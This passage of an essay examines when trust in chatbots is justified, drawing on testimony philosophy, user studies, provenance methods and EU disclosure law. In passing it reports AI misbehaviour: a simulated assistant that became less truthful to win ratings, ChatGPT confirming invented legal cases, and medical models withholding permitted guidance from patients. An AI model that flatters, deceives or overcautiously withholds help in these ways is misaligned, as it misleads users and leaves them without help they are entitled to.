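David Hume thought we are justified in believing what people tell us only because we have observed that their reports usually match the facts. Thomas Reid and, much later, C. A. J. Coady thought we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason not to. Their view explains how children learn so much before they can judge anyone's record, but critics worry that it permits gullibility.

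It is unclear whether default trust should extend to chatbots. Some philosophers limit it to cases where a norm requires the other person to do what we trust them to do. A pharmacist has a duty to give the right dose, so a customer may trust her without investigating her first. A chatbot has such a duty only in Simion and Kelp's modest sense, but its developer may have one in the ordinary sense.

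Those who demand independent reasons face a different difficulty. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys the strategies we use to judge more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a novel challenge. Fluency, as discussed in earlier sections, is one sign that no longer helps. But a chatbot's record on a particular kind of question can still give us an independent reason to trust it, just as Hume's observations of people did.

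The two sides disagree less once a user has learned that chatbots fabricate. This knowledge may be a defeater, which is information that removes the justification for a belief. It gives her a reason to doubt that an answer is likely to be true just because the system produced it, though it does not show that any particular answer is false. Even Reid and Coady would then expect her to have some reason for continuing to believe the system's answers.

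We believe doctors even though we know they make mistakes. Whether we are justified in believing a source depends on how often it is wrong about the kind of question we are asking. A user who learns that a chatbot invents one in a thousand answers about spelling should stay almost as confident in those answers, but if she learns that it invents four in ten answers about obscure legal cases, she is no longer justified in believing them. A user who knows only that chatbots "sometimes" fabricate answers cannot tell how often they do so for her kind of question, so she lacks good grounds for high confidence until she finds out more.

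To be justified in trusting an answer she has reason to doubt, a user needs evidence that she would be unlikely to get if the answer were invented. Suppose that an answer has an 80% chance of being right, or odds of 4 to 1. If carefully reading an independent source would confirm 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, confirmation multiplies the odds by 19 and should raise her confidence to about 99%. A second chatbot trained on much the same text might agree with 95% of right answers but also with 60% of wrong ones, so its agreement should raise her confidence only to about 86%. A reassuring reply from the first chatbot may be even weaker evidence.

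Defeaters can also mislead. Someone who has read only about the invented cases of 2023 may refuse to believe a newer system that almost never invents references. What she knows could justify her distrust even though it is misplaced, like that of the people fooled by Kelp and Simion's joker. Recent test results would remove her reason to suspect invented references, but they wouldn't show whether real sources support the system's claims.

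### The positions applied to three cases

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot when inheritance tax is due, and it answers correctly. In the first case, she believes the answer without checking, knowing only that the chatbot is usually right. In the second, she also checks the deadline on the tax authority's current page. In the third, she does not check the page, but she knows that independent accountants tested this version of the chatbot on 500 inheritance tax questions and found 495 of its answers correct.

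None of the philosophers discusses exactly these cases, but their views suggest the following verdicts:

| | Unchecked answer | After reading the source | Known record in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pritchard | Not knowledge, and trust is inappropriate | Can be knowledge | The record alone does not establish safety |
| Simion and Kelp | The chatbot may deserve trust on this question, but her evidence matters too | She has new evidence, but the chatbot is no more trustworthy | The record is good evidence that the chatbot deserves trust here |
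| Ferrario | Justified only if her way of judging the chatbot is reliable | Supports the answer, but says little about the chatbot as a whole | Justified if people who use such records usually judge systems well |
| Schneider | Not justified | Justified by the tax authority's page | May satisfy reliabilists until the next update, but not internalists |
| Default trust | Justified unless she has a defeater | Justified | Justified, because the record answers the worry about fabrication |
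| Independent reasons | Her general experience supports only limited confidence | Justified | Justified to the degree that the record supports |

They largely agree about the second case because the woman no longer depends on the chatbot's word. She trusts the tax authority, and the chatbot has only helped her find its page. That help is valuable, but it does not show that trust in the chatbot itself was justified.

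In the first case, her general experience with the chatbot gives her some reason to believe the answer, but she does not know whether tax is one of its weak subjects. She might reasonably use the date to plan her week, but she would be unwise to risk a large penalty on it when she could check it by reading one page.

The third case divides them most clearly. Pritchard could compare the woman to the lottery player, who also relies on favourable odds. But the odds in a lottery have nothing to do with which ticket loses, whereas the chatbot may have got 495 answers right because its training or its searches gave it the correct rules. The accountants could test this by asking each question in ten different ways. If the 495 answers stayed right every time, they could not easily have been false, and even Pritchard would have less reason to deny that she knows. If errors appeared at random, he would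 have a stronger case, though she could still be justified in being 99% confident.

If the developer then updated the chatbot, the accountants could retest it with just 50 of the old questions, chosen at random. A system whose accuracy had fallen to 90% would have only about a 0.5% chance of answering all 50 correctly (0.9⁵⁰), so a perfect score would give the woman good reason to keep trusting it about inheritance tax.

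## What the system and its user would have to do

The accountants' test gave the woman good reason to trust her chatbot about inheritance tax because the result depended on how accurate the chatbot was. If the chatbot had been right only 60% of the time, the accountants would have found about 300 correct answers out of 500 instead of 495, and she would have trusted it less. Someone who trusted the same chatbot for its tidy layout would have trusted it just as much at 60% accuracy.

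### Trust that would fall if the system got worse

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and colleagues, 2020) bases its definition of warranted trust on this difference. Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness at a specific job, such as stating tax deadlines correctly, causes it. Changing how well the system does that job would then change how much the person trusts it. Trust that comes from an attractive interface doesn't meet this definition, even if the model is good. Developers with large budgets tend to produce both accurate models and attractive interfaces, so the two often occur together, but making the model worse would leave the interface, and the trust it causes, unchanged.

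Jacovi and colleagues suggest testing whether trust is warranted by measuring people's trust, making the system better or worse, and then measuring trust again. Jones and colleagues' experiment on AI assistants came close to this, although it compared different groups of people. Only participants who learned the correct answers followed helpful assistants more often than unhelpful ones, so the others' trust was largely unwarranted.

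The definition should require that trust fall when the system gets worse, and by roughly the right amount. It now requires only that trust change, so it would count a person's trust as warranted even if it rose as the system got worse. This can happen, since the simulated shop assistant that Liang and colleagues trained became less truthful and got higher ratings. The amount matters because if a system's accuracy drops from 95% to 60% and a user's confidence drops from 95% to 93%, the system's decline has affected her trust, but she is still overconfident by 33 points.

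Justified trust depends on the person's grounds, so it differs slightly from warranted trust. A patient fooled by a forged medical licence has justified trust, but it isn't warranted, because the doctor's competence did not produce those grounds. If only excellent services could use a certain logo colour, the man who chose a service by that colour would have warranted trust but no good grounds that he knew of. A user should want both, so she needs evidence that she can recognise as evidence and that would have looked different if the system were bad.

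### Humility, access and fair treatment

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, describe what a system must provide for users to have adequate grounds to accept, check, challenge or reject a particular answer. They presuppose that the system is accurate and add three conditions:

- Humility: the system makes the limits of its competence clear. Its warnings tell users what to do about a limitation, and do not disappear when users ask for confirmation, unless there is new evidence.
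- Access: users can see which evidence supports which claim and why the system retrieved it, and they can challenge or correct the answer.
- Resistance to epistemic injustice: the system does not give people less credit as sources of knowledge, or take their need for guidance less seriously, because of who they seem to be.

"Humility" here describes a system's behavior and does not imply that the system has a mind. By this standard, ChatGPT failed twice in *Mata v. Avianca*, first by giving no warning and then by confirming the invented cases. A test that scored only first answers would have missed the second failure.

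Access requires more than citations, because a cited source may be real and still not support the claim. Karnatak and colleagues also want users to be able to inspect what the system retrieved, which would help them detect misleading selections of true statements. If the system retrieved ten studies of a treatment and cited only the four favourable ones, a user who could see all ten would know to ask why.

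One of their medical cases involves all three conditions. The IatroBench benchmark tested six AI models on 60 clinical scenarios for harm from withholding help as well as from dangerous advice. In 22 scenarios, the researchers presented the same clinical facts either as a patient's question or as a physician's. The five models in this comparison gave physicians more complete guidance. In one example, a psychiatrist got detailed advice on safely reducing a medicine's dose, while a patient with the same problem was told only to see a professional. The scenarios described people who could not get such help or had already tried, so this advice left them with nothing to do.

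Karnatak and colleagues see the clearest failure in the third condition, because the system weighed the need for guidance differently depending on the person's apparent profession. Access also failed, since the patient could not see what the system had withheld or how to challenge the refusal. Humility may have failed too, since the patient could not tell whether the model lacked the information, training had led it to withhold the information, or a filter had removed it. The patient might wrongly conclude that nobody knows a safe way to reduce the dose.

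A system can have good reasons to give physicians more detail, since they can examine the patient and notice when something goes wrong. Karnatak and colleagues accept such differences if they are justified and the system discloses them. A better reply to the patient would at least tell her that guidance on reducing the dose exists, explain why the system was not giving it, and point her to a published guideline.

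Judging whether a refusal is harmful is also difficult. An AI grader found no harm from withholding in 73% of the responses that a physician had rated harmful. A developer who relied on such a grader could make a chatbot less helpful while believing it had become safer.

### Whether all three conditions are necessary

Karnatak and colleagues argue that each condition is necessary because a system could meet the other two and still have a serious defect. For example, it could show its sources and respect its users but sound far too confident. They conclude that evaluators should set a minimum for each condition rather than average the scores. This is sensible because an average would hide a serious weakness. Scores of 9, 9 and 3 out of 10 have the same average as three scores of 7.

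However, a defect in a system does not always make it wrong to rely on its answers. People have good reason to trust a pocket calculator's sums, even though it gives no warning about its limits and few people could inspect its circuits. The woman who knows that her chatbot got 495 of 500 tax questions right may not need a warning or a source with each answer either. Karnatak and colleagues could reply that the minimum depends on the context and that their framework is for high-stakes work. They also accept that audits might make up for a company's secrecy about how its system works. But if a good enough test record can lower the minimum to almost nothing, humility and access are not strictly necessary. Like a test record, they are ways of giving users evidence about which answers to believe.

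The third condition concerns either knowledge or fairness, depending on who is relying on the system. Karnatak and colleagues discuss an audit of three models that match résumés to job descriptions. The auditors changed only the names on the résumés, and the models favoured names associated with White people in 85.1% of the racial comparisons. This is unfair to the applicants, but it also misleads a recruiter who takes the ranking as evidence of the applicants' qualifications, because names affect the ranking even though they are irrelevant to qualifications.

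The psychiatrist in the IatroBench example, by contrast, has little reason to doubt what the system told him about the dose, even though it treated the patient worse than it treated him. For him, the third condition is mainly about fairness, and he can be justified in relying on a system that fails it. The condition still matters to anyone who uses a test record, because a system that is accurate for one group may be less accurate for another. If the accountants wrote their 500 questions in professional language, their results are weaker evidence of how well the chatbot answers someone who writes in broken English.

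Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, propose a rather different list for AI agents that gather and produce knowledge with little supervision. They work at Google, which develops such systems. They would require demonstrable competence, falsifiability and "epistemically virtuous" behaviour, which includes truthfulness, intellectual humility and a readiness to revise mistaken claims.

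| What the system must do | Karnatak and colleagues | Marchal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Be accurate | Presupposed | Demonstrable competence |
| Admit its limits | Humility | Part of virtuous behaviour |
| Let people check its answers | Access | Falsifiability |
| Treat people fairly as sources of knowledge | Resistance to epistemic injustice | A possible goal for society, not one of the three properties |

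Marchal and colleagues want experts to test systems' competence against agreed standards before widespread release, and to keep testing whether the systems stay accurate as facts change. For example, a system updated to name a new pope should also update related claims about the Catholic Church's views. Systems should also be able to distinguish established facts from inferences, opinions and speculation, and to explain why experts disagree.

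Falsifiability means that people can find out if a claim is wrong. The system should state its evidence, how it weighed conflicting evidence, and what would make its conclusion false. Marchal and colleagues also want a faithful account of how it reached the conclusion, because the reasoning that current models write out can be a plausible justification for an answer that was already fixed. Such an account may not matter for a simple fact, since a user who can read a tax deadline on the tax authority's page does not need to know how the chatbot found it. It matters more when the answer depends on a judgement, such as how much weight to give a badly run study.

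### Whether humility is easy to imitate

A chatbot can produce "I may be wrong about this" as easily as "I am certain". If developers learn that users trust chatbots that sound modest, they could train their chatbots to sound that way without making their warnings any more informative.

Suppose two systems each answer 1,000 questions, get 800 right, and put warnings on 200 of their answers. One puts 120 of its warnings on the 200 wrong answers, while the other places all of its warnings at random.

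| | Answers with a warning that are right | Answers without a warning that are right | Discrimination of a user who accepts only answers without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective warnings | 40% | 90% | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |
| Random warnings | 80% | 80% | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 |

A user who reads one answer cannot tell a system that warns selectively from one that only sounds humble, but someone who checks a few hundred answers can. Any system can imitate a humble tone, but it can attach its warnings to the incorrect answers only if it has some information about which ones are incorrect. Humility is therefore a good sign of reliability only if someone checks how often the warnings match the errors. Scoring rules that reward abstention also give developers a reason to make their systems selective about when they express doubt.

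High accuracy does not guarantee selective warnings. Karnatak and colleagues cite MetaMedQA, which tests whether models detect when the correct answer to a medical question is missing from the options. Models that did well on ordinary medical tests did not necessarily detect the missing answer.

A warning that appears with every answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it cannot help users decide which answers to believe. This may be why the notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" failed in a randomised trial on clinical decisions (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026, *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*).

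Users also have to understand what a warning or refusal means. Karnatak co-wrote a study of AVA, a chatbot that answers policy questions from a collection of reports. When the collection held about 50 reports, AVA declined 40% to 70% of questions, and users thought it was not very capable. After the collection grew to more than 4,000 reports, AVA declined fewer than 10%, and users began to take a refusal as a sign that the evidence was lacking. Their attitude may have changed partly because the chatbot improved, but the change suggests that people pay more attention to refusals that are rare and come with reasons.

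### What a user must check, and what it costs

Hila argues that people who do not themselves understand why a claim is true should consistently assess the reliability of its source, at least within their own areas of competence. By this standard, a lawyer using a chatbot must check its account of case law more carefully than a curious student must.

Checking an answer is worthwhile if the harm it prevents, on average, outweighs the time and effort it takes. Suppose that a check takes two minutes and always exposes an error, and that acting on a wrong answer wastes an hour. If 10% of answers are wrong, each check saves six minutes on average. If 1% are wrong, it saves only 36 seconds, so the user would do better not to check. A wrong dose of medicine could do so much harm that checking would be worthwhile even at a 1% error rate.

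To make this decision, a user needs to know roughly how often the system is wrong about her kind of question. She can find out by checking a random sample of its answers. If the system gets a share p of its answers wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen answers contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. She can work out the highest error rate that would still have a 5% chance of producing a perfect sample:

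(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If the user finds no errors in a sample of n outputs, she can be 95% confident that the system's error rate is below about 3/n. This means that a system with a higher rate would produce such a sample less than 5% of the time.

| Answers checked, all correct | Error rate is below about | Time at two minutes per check |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1 hour |
| 100 | 3% | 3 hours 20 minutes |
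| 300 | 1% | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 hours |

If she finds a single error among 300 answers, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

Few people would spend ten hours finding out whether they can stop checking a chatbot, since they would have to skip another 300 checks to recover the time. It makes more sense for one competent person to do the work and publish the result, as the accountants did. If the result is good, others are permitted, but not obliged, to trust the system on such questions. Manzini and colleagues draw this distinction when they explain what they mean by justified trust.

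### When the bound fails

The calculation assumes that later questions resemble the ones in the sample. Suppose a user checks 300 answers about ordinary tax rules, where the chatbot gets one answer in 1,000 wrong. She has a 74% chance of finding no errors (0.999³⁰⁰). If she finds none, she still has no bound on the error rate for questions about foreign trusts, where the chatbot might be wrong 20% of the time. The sample also has to be random. If she checks only the answers that look suspicious, or only the ones that are easy to look up, 3/n does not apply to the rest.

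Like any test record, the bound applies only to the version of the system she tested. Even if the system isn't updated, its answers can become outdated when the tax rules change.

A more serious problem is that the checker may not recognise errors. If she notices only half of them and finds none in 300 answers, she can conclude only that the error rate is below about 2%. If she notices one in ten, she can conclude only that it is below about 10%. The general bound is 3/(n × d), where n is the number of answers she checks and d is the share of errors she would notice. She usually does not know d, and the errors she misses are likely to be the plausible ones.

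Expertise and training may not be enough to protect users from errors in AI advice. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. Those whose advice contained deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose advice was free of errors. Their task was to diagnose the cases rather than check the advice, and they might have caught more errors if they had compared each claim with a textbook. Someone checking an AI's answer should make that comparison rather than rely on whether the answer looks right.

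Jacovi and colleagues add that a test has to measure what the user cares about. If she wants a fair picture of the evidence, the checker has to judge each answer as a whole, which takes much longer than two minutes.

### Whether stated uncertainty helps

Most users will never check hundreds of answers, so researchers have tried to help them judge each answer as they read it. Lowering their trust in AI is not enough. In an experiment reported in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a warning about AI as a source of information reduced people's general trust in AI but not the influence of its false statements on their reasoning.

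A system could instead show how uncertain it is about each answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 Americans who had no medical occupation. Each participant read a model's answers to eight difficult medical questions, four of them right and four wrong, and could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw one figure for the whole answer, a figure for each step of the argument, or shading on the words the model was least sure of. The researchers' estimates imply these results:

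| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 83% | 52% | 0.31 |
| One figure for the answer | 77% | 55% | 0.22 |
| A figure for each step | 82% | 52% | 0.30 |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 0.31 |

None of the displays improved discrimination. It was lower with a single figure, but that difference could be due to chance. Shaded words made people agree with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. Figures for each step made people check less. Those who saw them followed links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and also searched the web less. They may have treated the figures as a substitute for checking.

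Uncertainty information may still be useful despite this result. The researchers used typical estimates from GPT-4o-mini, not ones selected for quality, and such estimates are often overconfident when the answer is wrong. If the estimates barely differ between right and wrong answers, no way of displaying them can help, but better estimates might. Still, the result agrees with Li and Aral's experiment, in which highlighting uncertain statements lowered trust without any evidence that readers doubted the statements that deserved it.

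### Whether sources and visible contradictions help

Providing sources has worked somewhat better. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 Americans eight difficult factual questions along with an AI system's answers, half of which were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither.

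| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | −0.11 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.05 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 0.05 |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 0.03 |

Without help, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as a useful aid should, but people with sources still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers.

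These sources were also unusually good. All were real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate. Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When people did click, they answered 60% of the questions correctly, compared with 49% when they did not, and took about a minute longer. The links may not explain the whole difference, since careful people may click more often. But the extra minute is worthwhile if it prevents even a few serious errors.

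Participants were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation visibly contradicted itself. They accepted 70% of these answers, compared with 83% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. One contradictory explanation claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. Only three of the questions had contradictory explanations, so other features of those questions could account for the difference. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment cannot show whether people would reject a right answer because of a slip in its explanation.

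### Whether added friction helps

Another approach, cognitive forcing, interrupts users' automatic acceptance of AI output, for example by making them commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that in simple, single decisions, cognitive forcing has reduced overreliance more dependably than explanations have. But three versions of it did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations when 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent.

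The kind of prompt seems to matter. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several kinds in AI-assisted writing and measured how often people missed errors in the AI's plans and drafts. People missed the fewest errors when the prompts concerned the plan's assumptions and the most when the prompts posed "what if" questions, and this was the only statistically significant difference between groups. The experiment also measured how often people doubted work that contained no errors.

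Friction probably helps most when it makes checking easier as well as slowing the user down. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. A completed sudoku, for example, is faster to check than to solve. A summary of a long contract is harder to check, because finding out whether it omits anything important may require reading the whole contract.

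Karnatak and colleagues propose "calibrated friction", which slows users down more when relying on an answer is riskier. A casual question would get a quick reply, while a legal answer with conflicting sources might require the user to open those sources first. They also point out that slowing people down does not help if it directs their attention to a misleading sign. A user who spends longer studying a badly calibrated confidence score may only become surer of a wrong answer. Friction should therefore direct users to evidence outside the model's own assessment, such as whether the sources agree.

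According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), measures that make people deliberate can reduce overreliance, but users rate them less favourably. Developers may therefore hesitate to add them, and a company that trains its system or chooses its designs based on user satisfaction would tend to remove them.

Users can take some steps themselves to avoid accepting a chatbot's answers too quickly. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers planted false information in a chatbot's answers and recorded how people worked with them. Those who adopted little of it tended to read the task carefully at the start, check the chatbot's answer and then work more independently. Those who adopted more kept returning to the chatbot's answers. Some of them had doubts and asked the chatbot follow-up questions, but still accepted the false information.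 They might have done better to check another source.

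## What institutions and the information environment would have to provide

Few people have time to test a chatbot on everything they ask it, so most have to depend on others who check it, like the accountants in the earlier example. They also need some reason to trust those checkers.

### Default trust in a network of sources

The philosopher Neil Levy argues in *In Trust We Trust* (2022) that members of a well-functioning network of sources should trust one another by default and question a speaker's sincerity only when they notice signs of possible deception. Science depends on such trust. The paper that reported the detection of the Higgs boson had more than 5,000 authors, none of whom could have verified all the others' work. A scientist who spent her whole career checking the work she relies on could cover only a tiny part of it and would have no time to contribute her own.

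Levy defends this view against two embarrassing cases. In 2017 and 2018, three authors submitted 20 hoax papers to journals in fields such as gender studies, and the journals had accepted seven by the time the hoax came to light. In 2020, a neuroscientist announced on Twitter that an anonymous anthropology professor had died of COVID-19, then admitted that she had invented the professor. Some of the people she fooled said they should have known. The "professor" had used stock photos and asked for donations through the neuroscientist's account.

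Levy replies that a real professor hiding her identity from her employer might have done the same. Readers who start looking for such signs find them everywhere, so trying to be slightly more suspicious tends to turn into general distrust. Because most speakers are honest, stricter readers would probably reject more honest people than frauds.

Levy's argument holds only if fraud is rare enough for the benefits of default trust to outweigh the harm. He expects good networks to keep it rare. People become more alert as they encounter more fraud, often without noticing the change, and networks contain many people who can expose it. For example, journalists and a journal exposed the hoax papers when they tried to confirm the identity of a supposed author.

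Generated content weakens both protections. People cannot learn from errors they never discover, and fluent text lacks many of the signs that used to alert them. Generated content can also overwhelm the people who check. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 honest papers and 10 fraudulent ones each year, and its reviewers accept 300 of the honest papers and one of the fraudulent ones. About one in 300 of its published papers is fraudulent. If language models raise the number of fraudulent submissions to 1,000 and the reviewers still reject 90% of them, the journal will publish 100 fraudulent papers alongside 300 honest ones, so a quarter of its published papers will be fraudulent.

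Medical journals seem to be far from this point. Topaz's team found that about one in 277 biomedical papers from early 2026 contained at least one fabricated reference, so a reader can still reasonably assume a given reference exists. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote at least part of about 9% of American news articles, but the estimate doesn't measure how many of those articles are wrong. Default trust is much harder to defend for anonymous social media posts, where no editor has checked the claims and ten accounts may be repeating one chatbot's answer.

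### When fabrication stops paying

Networks also discourage fraud by punishing it. Marchal and colleagues count penalties for intellectual dishonesty among the institutions that make human experts credible. For someone who weighs only the average costs and benefits, and who keeps the gain even if caught, fabrication stops paying when:

probability of detection × penalty > gain

Similarly, a penalty deters carelessness only if it costs more on average than the carelessness saves. Suppose a lawyer saves $1,000 worth of time by not checking a brief that a chatbot drafted. If 20% of such briefs contain an invented case and the court catches half of those, her chance of a penalty is 10%. A $5,000 penalty then costs her $500 on average, so she still comes out ahead by skipping the check. The penalty would have to exceed $10,000 to change that.

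| Unchecked briefs with an invented case | Share of those the court catches | Chance of a penalty | Penalty that would equal the $1,000 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 10% | $10,000 |
| 20% | 90% | 18% | about $5,600 |
| 2% | 50% | 1% | $100,000 |

The last row implies that as chatbots invent fewer cases, courts have fewer occasions to punish lawyers who don't check, so the same penalty deters them less. This matters less if the remaining errors are harmless, but better chatbots may still misdescribe real cases, which courts find harder to catch. Real lawyers also worry about their reputations, so court sanctions for invented citations may deter them more than the fines alone would.

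Penalties can influence developers in the same way, because a company can compare the cost of testing its chatbot with the fines and lost customers it risks by not testing. They can't influence the chatbot directly, because a language model has no money or career to lose. A fine on a lawyer does not change the model's parameters, and its behaviour changes only if somebody retrains it, restricts it or connects it to better sources. The scoring rules that deduct points for wrong answers work as penalties only because developers can use them to decide how to train their models.

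Fraud is harder to deter when it costs almost nothing to produce. As Levy notes about scam emails, senders can profit even if nearly everyone recognises the scam. Suppose a million messages cost $100 to produce and send, and ten recipients each lose $500. The sender makes $4,900 even though 99.999% of recipients weren't fooled. Greater vigilance might save a few of the victims, and penalties work only if someone can identify the sender.

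### How signed records and watermarks work

Provenance is a verifiable record of where a piece of content came from and how it changed. The best-known standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations. For a photograph, it works roughly like this:

1. The camera calculates a hash, a short code that would almost certainly be different if anyone changed the image data.
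2. It writes a record that contains the hash and details such as the device and the time.
3. It signs the record with a secret key. A certificate links the matching public key to the signer, such as the camera's manufacturer.
4. A viewer's software recalculates the hash, uses the public key to check the signature, and checks whether it recognises the organisation that issued the certificate.

An editing program can add its own signed record that refers to the earlier one, creating a chain. If a forger changes the picture without updating the record, the hash in the record no longer matches the picture. The forger cannot produce a valid new camera signature without the camera's key.

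Removing a picture's signed record is much easier than forging it. A screenshot makes a new file without the record, and some websites delete it when users upload a picture. The result looks like any other unsigned picture, and most genuine pictures are unsigned too.

A watermark is a pattern within the content itself, so it can survive copying. In a method for text that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, a secret rule uses the preceding word to divide the possible next words into "green" and "red" ones. The model slightly favours green words, which readers do not notice. If each group contains half of the words, someone who knows the rule can count the green words g in a text of n words and calculate:

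z = (g − n/2) ÷ √(n/4)

The z-score measures how far the count of green words is above the average for unmarked text, in standard deviations. If 130 of 200 words are green, z is about 4.2, which unmarked text would reach by chance less than once in 50,000 times. If someone rewrites half of the text, leaving about 115 green words, z falls to about 2.1, which unmarked text reaches about once in 50 times. A teacher who treated that score as proof would accuse about 20 of every 1,000 students who wrote their own essays. Short answers are also hard to watermark, since unmarked text would reach 13 green words out of 20 about 13% of the time.

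Watermarks in pictures and sound are small changes that people do not notice. Heavy compression, cropping or processing by another AI model can weaken or remove them. People who run a model on their own computers may be able to switch the watermark off.

| Method | What it can establish | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed record | Who signed the file, and whether anyone has changed it since | Screenshots, deletion of the record, a stolen key |
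| Watermark | That a particular kind of system probably made the content | Rewriting, translation, heavy compression, switching it off |

Each method fails in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them. Cooley's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Released* (2025) reports that the experts drafting a European code on AI-generated content considered no single technique sufficient. According to the law firm PLMJ, the final code includes signed, time-stamped records and watermarks that are hard to remove, with fingerprinting and logging as supplements. In fingerprinting, which suits pictures and sound better, a developer stores a code that helps it recognise copies of its system's output. In logging, which suits text better, the developer keeps a record of that output.

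None of these methods establishes that content is true. A camera can validly sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake. A signed, unaltered photograph of a flood can mislead if somebody presents it as a picture of a different town. Marchal and colleagues add that the use of AI does not prove that content is untrustworthy, since a photographer might use it only to remove a distracting background. The answer that cited only four favourable studies would be just as misleading with a perfect record of its origin.

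Knowing the origin can still help people judge whether content is true. A signature shows that a video came from a particular newspaper and not from someone using its logo, which gives people a reason to believe the video if the newspaper has a good record. The signature would also make it harder for a politician to claim the liar's dividend by calling the video fake. But if somebody added an AI watermark to genuine footage, it could make the footage easier to dismiss.

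### What labels do to unlabelled content

Most people will not inspect a signature, so they depend on labels that websites or publishers display. In Li and Aral's experiment, described earlier, an AI label hardly changed trust in search answers. Labels might still change how people judge unlabeled content, because readers who see warnings on some false items may take the absence of a warning as a sign that an item is true.

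In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues report an experiment with 5,271 people. Warnings on some false headlines made people believe those headlines less, but made them believe headlines without warnings more than they would have if there had been no warnings. In a second experiment, with 1,568 people, a similar effect appeared in decisions about what to share. It disappeared when the researchers also labelled some true headlines as verified.

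Such a reaction can be reasonable. Suppose that a reader sees 60 genuine pictures and 40 fakes, and that a website correctly labels some of the fakes. The fewer unlabelled fakes remain, the more confidence an unlabelled picture deserves:

| Fakes that the website labels | Unlabelled pictures | Share of unlabelled pictures that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60% |
| 4 of 40 | 96 | 62.5% |
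| 20 of 40 | 80 | 75% |
| 36 of 40 | 64 | about 94% |

Suppose a website shows 100 pictures, 40 of them fake, and labels only four of the fakes. A reader who assumes that it labels every fake will be certain that the other 96 pictures are real. Because 36 of them are fake, she will be overconfident by 37.5 percentage points. The website could reduce this error by publishing an estimate of how many fakes it misses. It could also label verified items, as in Pennycook and colleagues' second experiment, so that readers know an unlabelled item has not necessarily passed a check.

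Pennycook and colleagues tested warnings that headlines were false. A notice that AI made something has a different meaning, so the strength of the effect for AI labels is uncertain. But many readers probably treat "made by AI" as a warning about truth, so they seem likely to make the same mistake.

### The law in December 2026

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to disclose certain uses of AI. The European Commission explains that companies that develop AI systems (providers) must mark generated content in a way that software can detect. The marks must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable (different companies' software should be able to read them). Those that use the systems professionally (deployers) have separate duties. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties, but a 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, gave providers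 of existing systems four more months.

| Who must act | What they must do | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | Tell people that they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers of new generative systems | Mark generated content | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August | Mark generated content | 2 December 2026 |
| Deployers | Disclose deepfakes, and texts on matters of public interest that had no human review or editorial control | 2 August 2026 |

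All these duties now apply, but much content will remain unmarked. The law firm Cobalt notes that companies need not mark content that was in circulation before 2 August, although the Commission recommends it where technically feasible. The deployers' duties also do not cover people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Readers therefore cannot conclude that unmarked content is human-made.

The code that PLMJ describes is one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Commission explains that signatories can rely on the code's measures to demonstrate compliance, while other companies have to show each national authority that their own methods are adequate. However, signing is not a complete defence, because under the Omnibus such codes do not create a legal presumption of compliance.

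Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, reports that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, so even a 1% chance of that fine would cancel a €3 million saving from not marking its content. Authorities may impose much smaller fines, though, and they first have to find the violation.

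The Omnibus makes this somewhat easier for systems that the EU's AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot whose provider also developed the underlying model. The Office can order companies to give it access to a system and explain how it works, and can appoint independent experts and auditors. It can also seek fines for misleading replies. These powers partly address Schneider's worry that only a developer can examine its chatbot. But the Office "may" appoint auditors, so the law does not guarantee an independent audit of every important chatbot.

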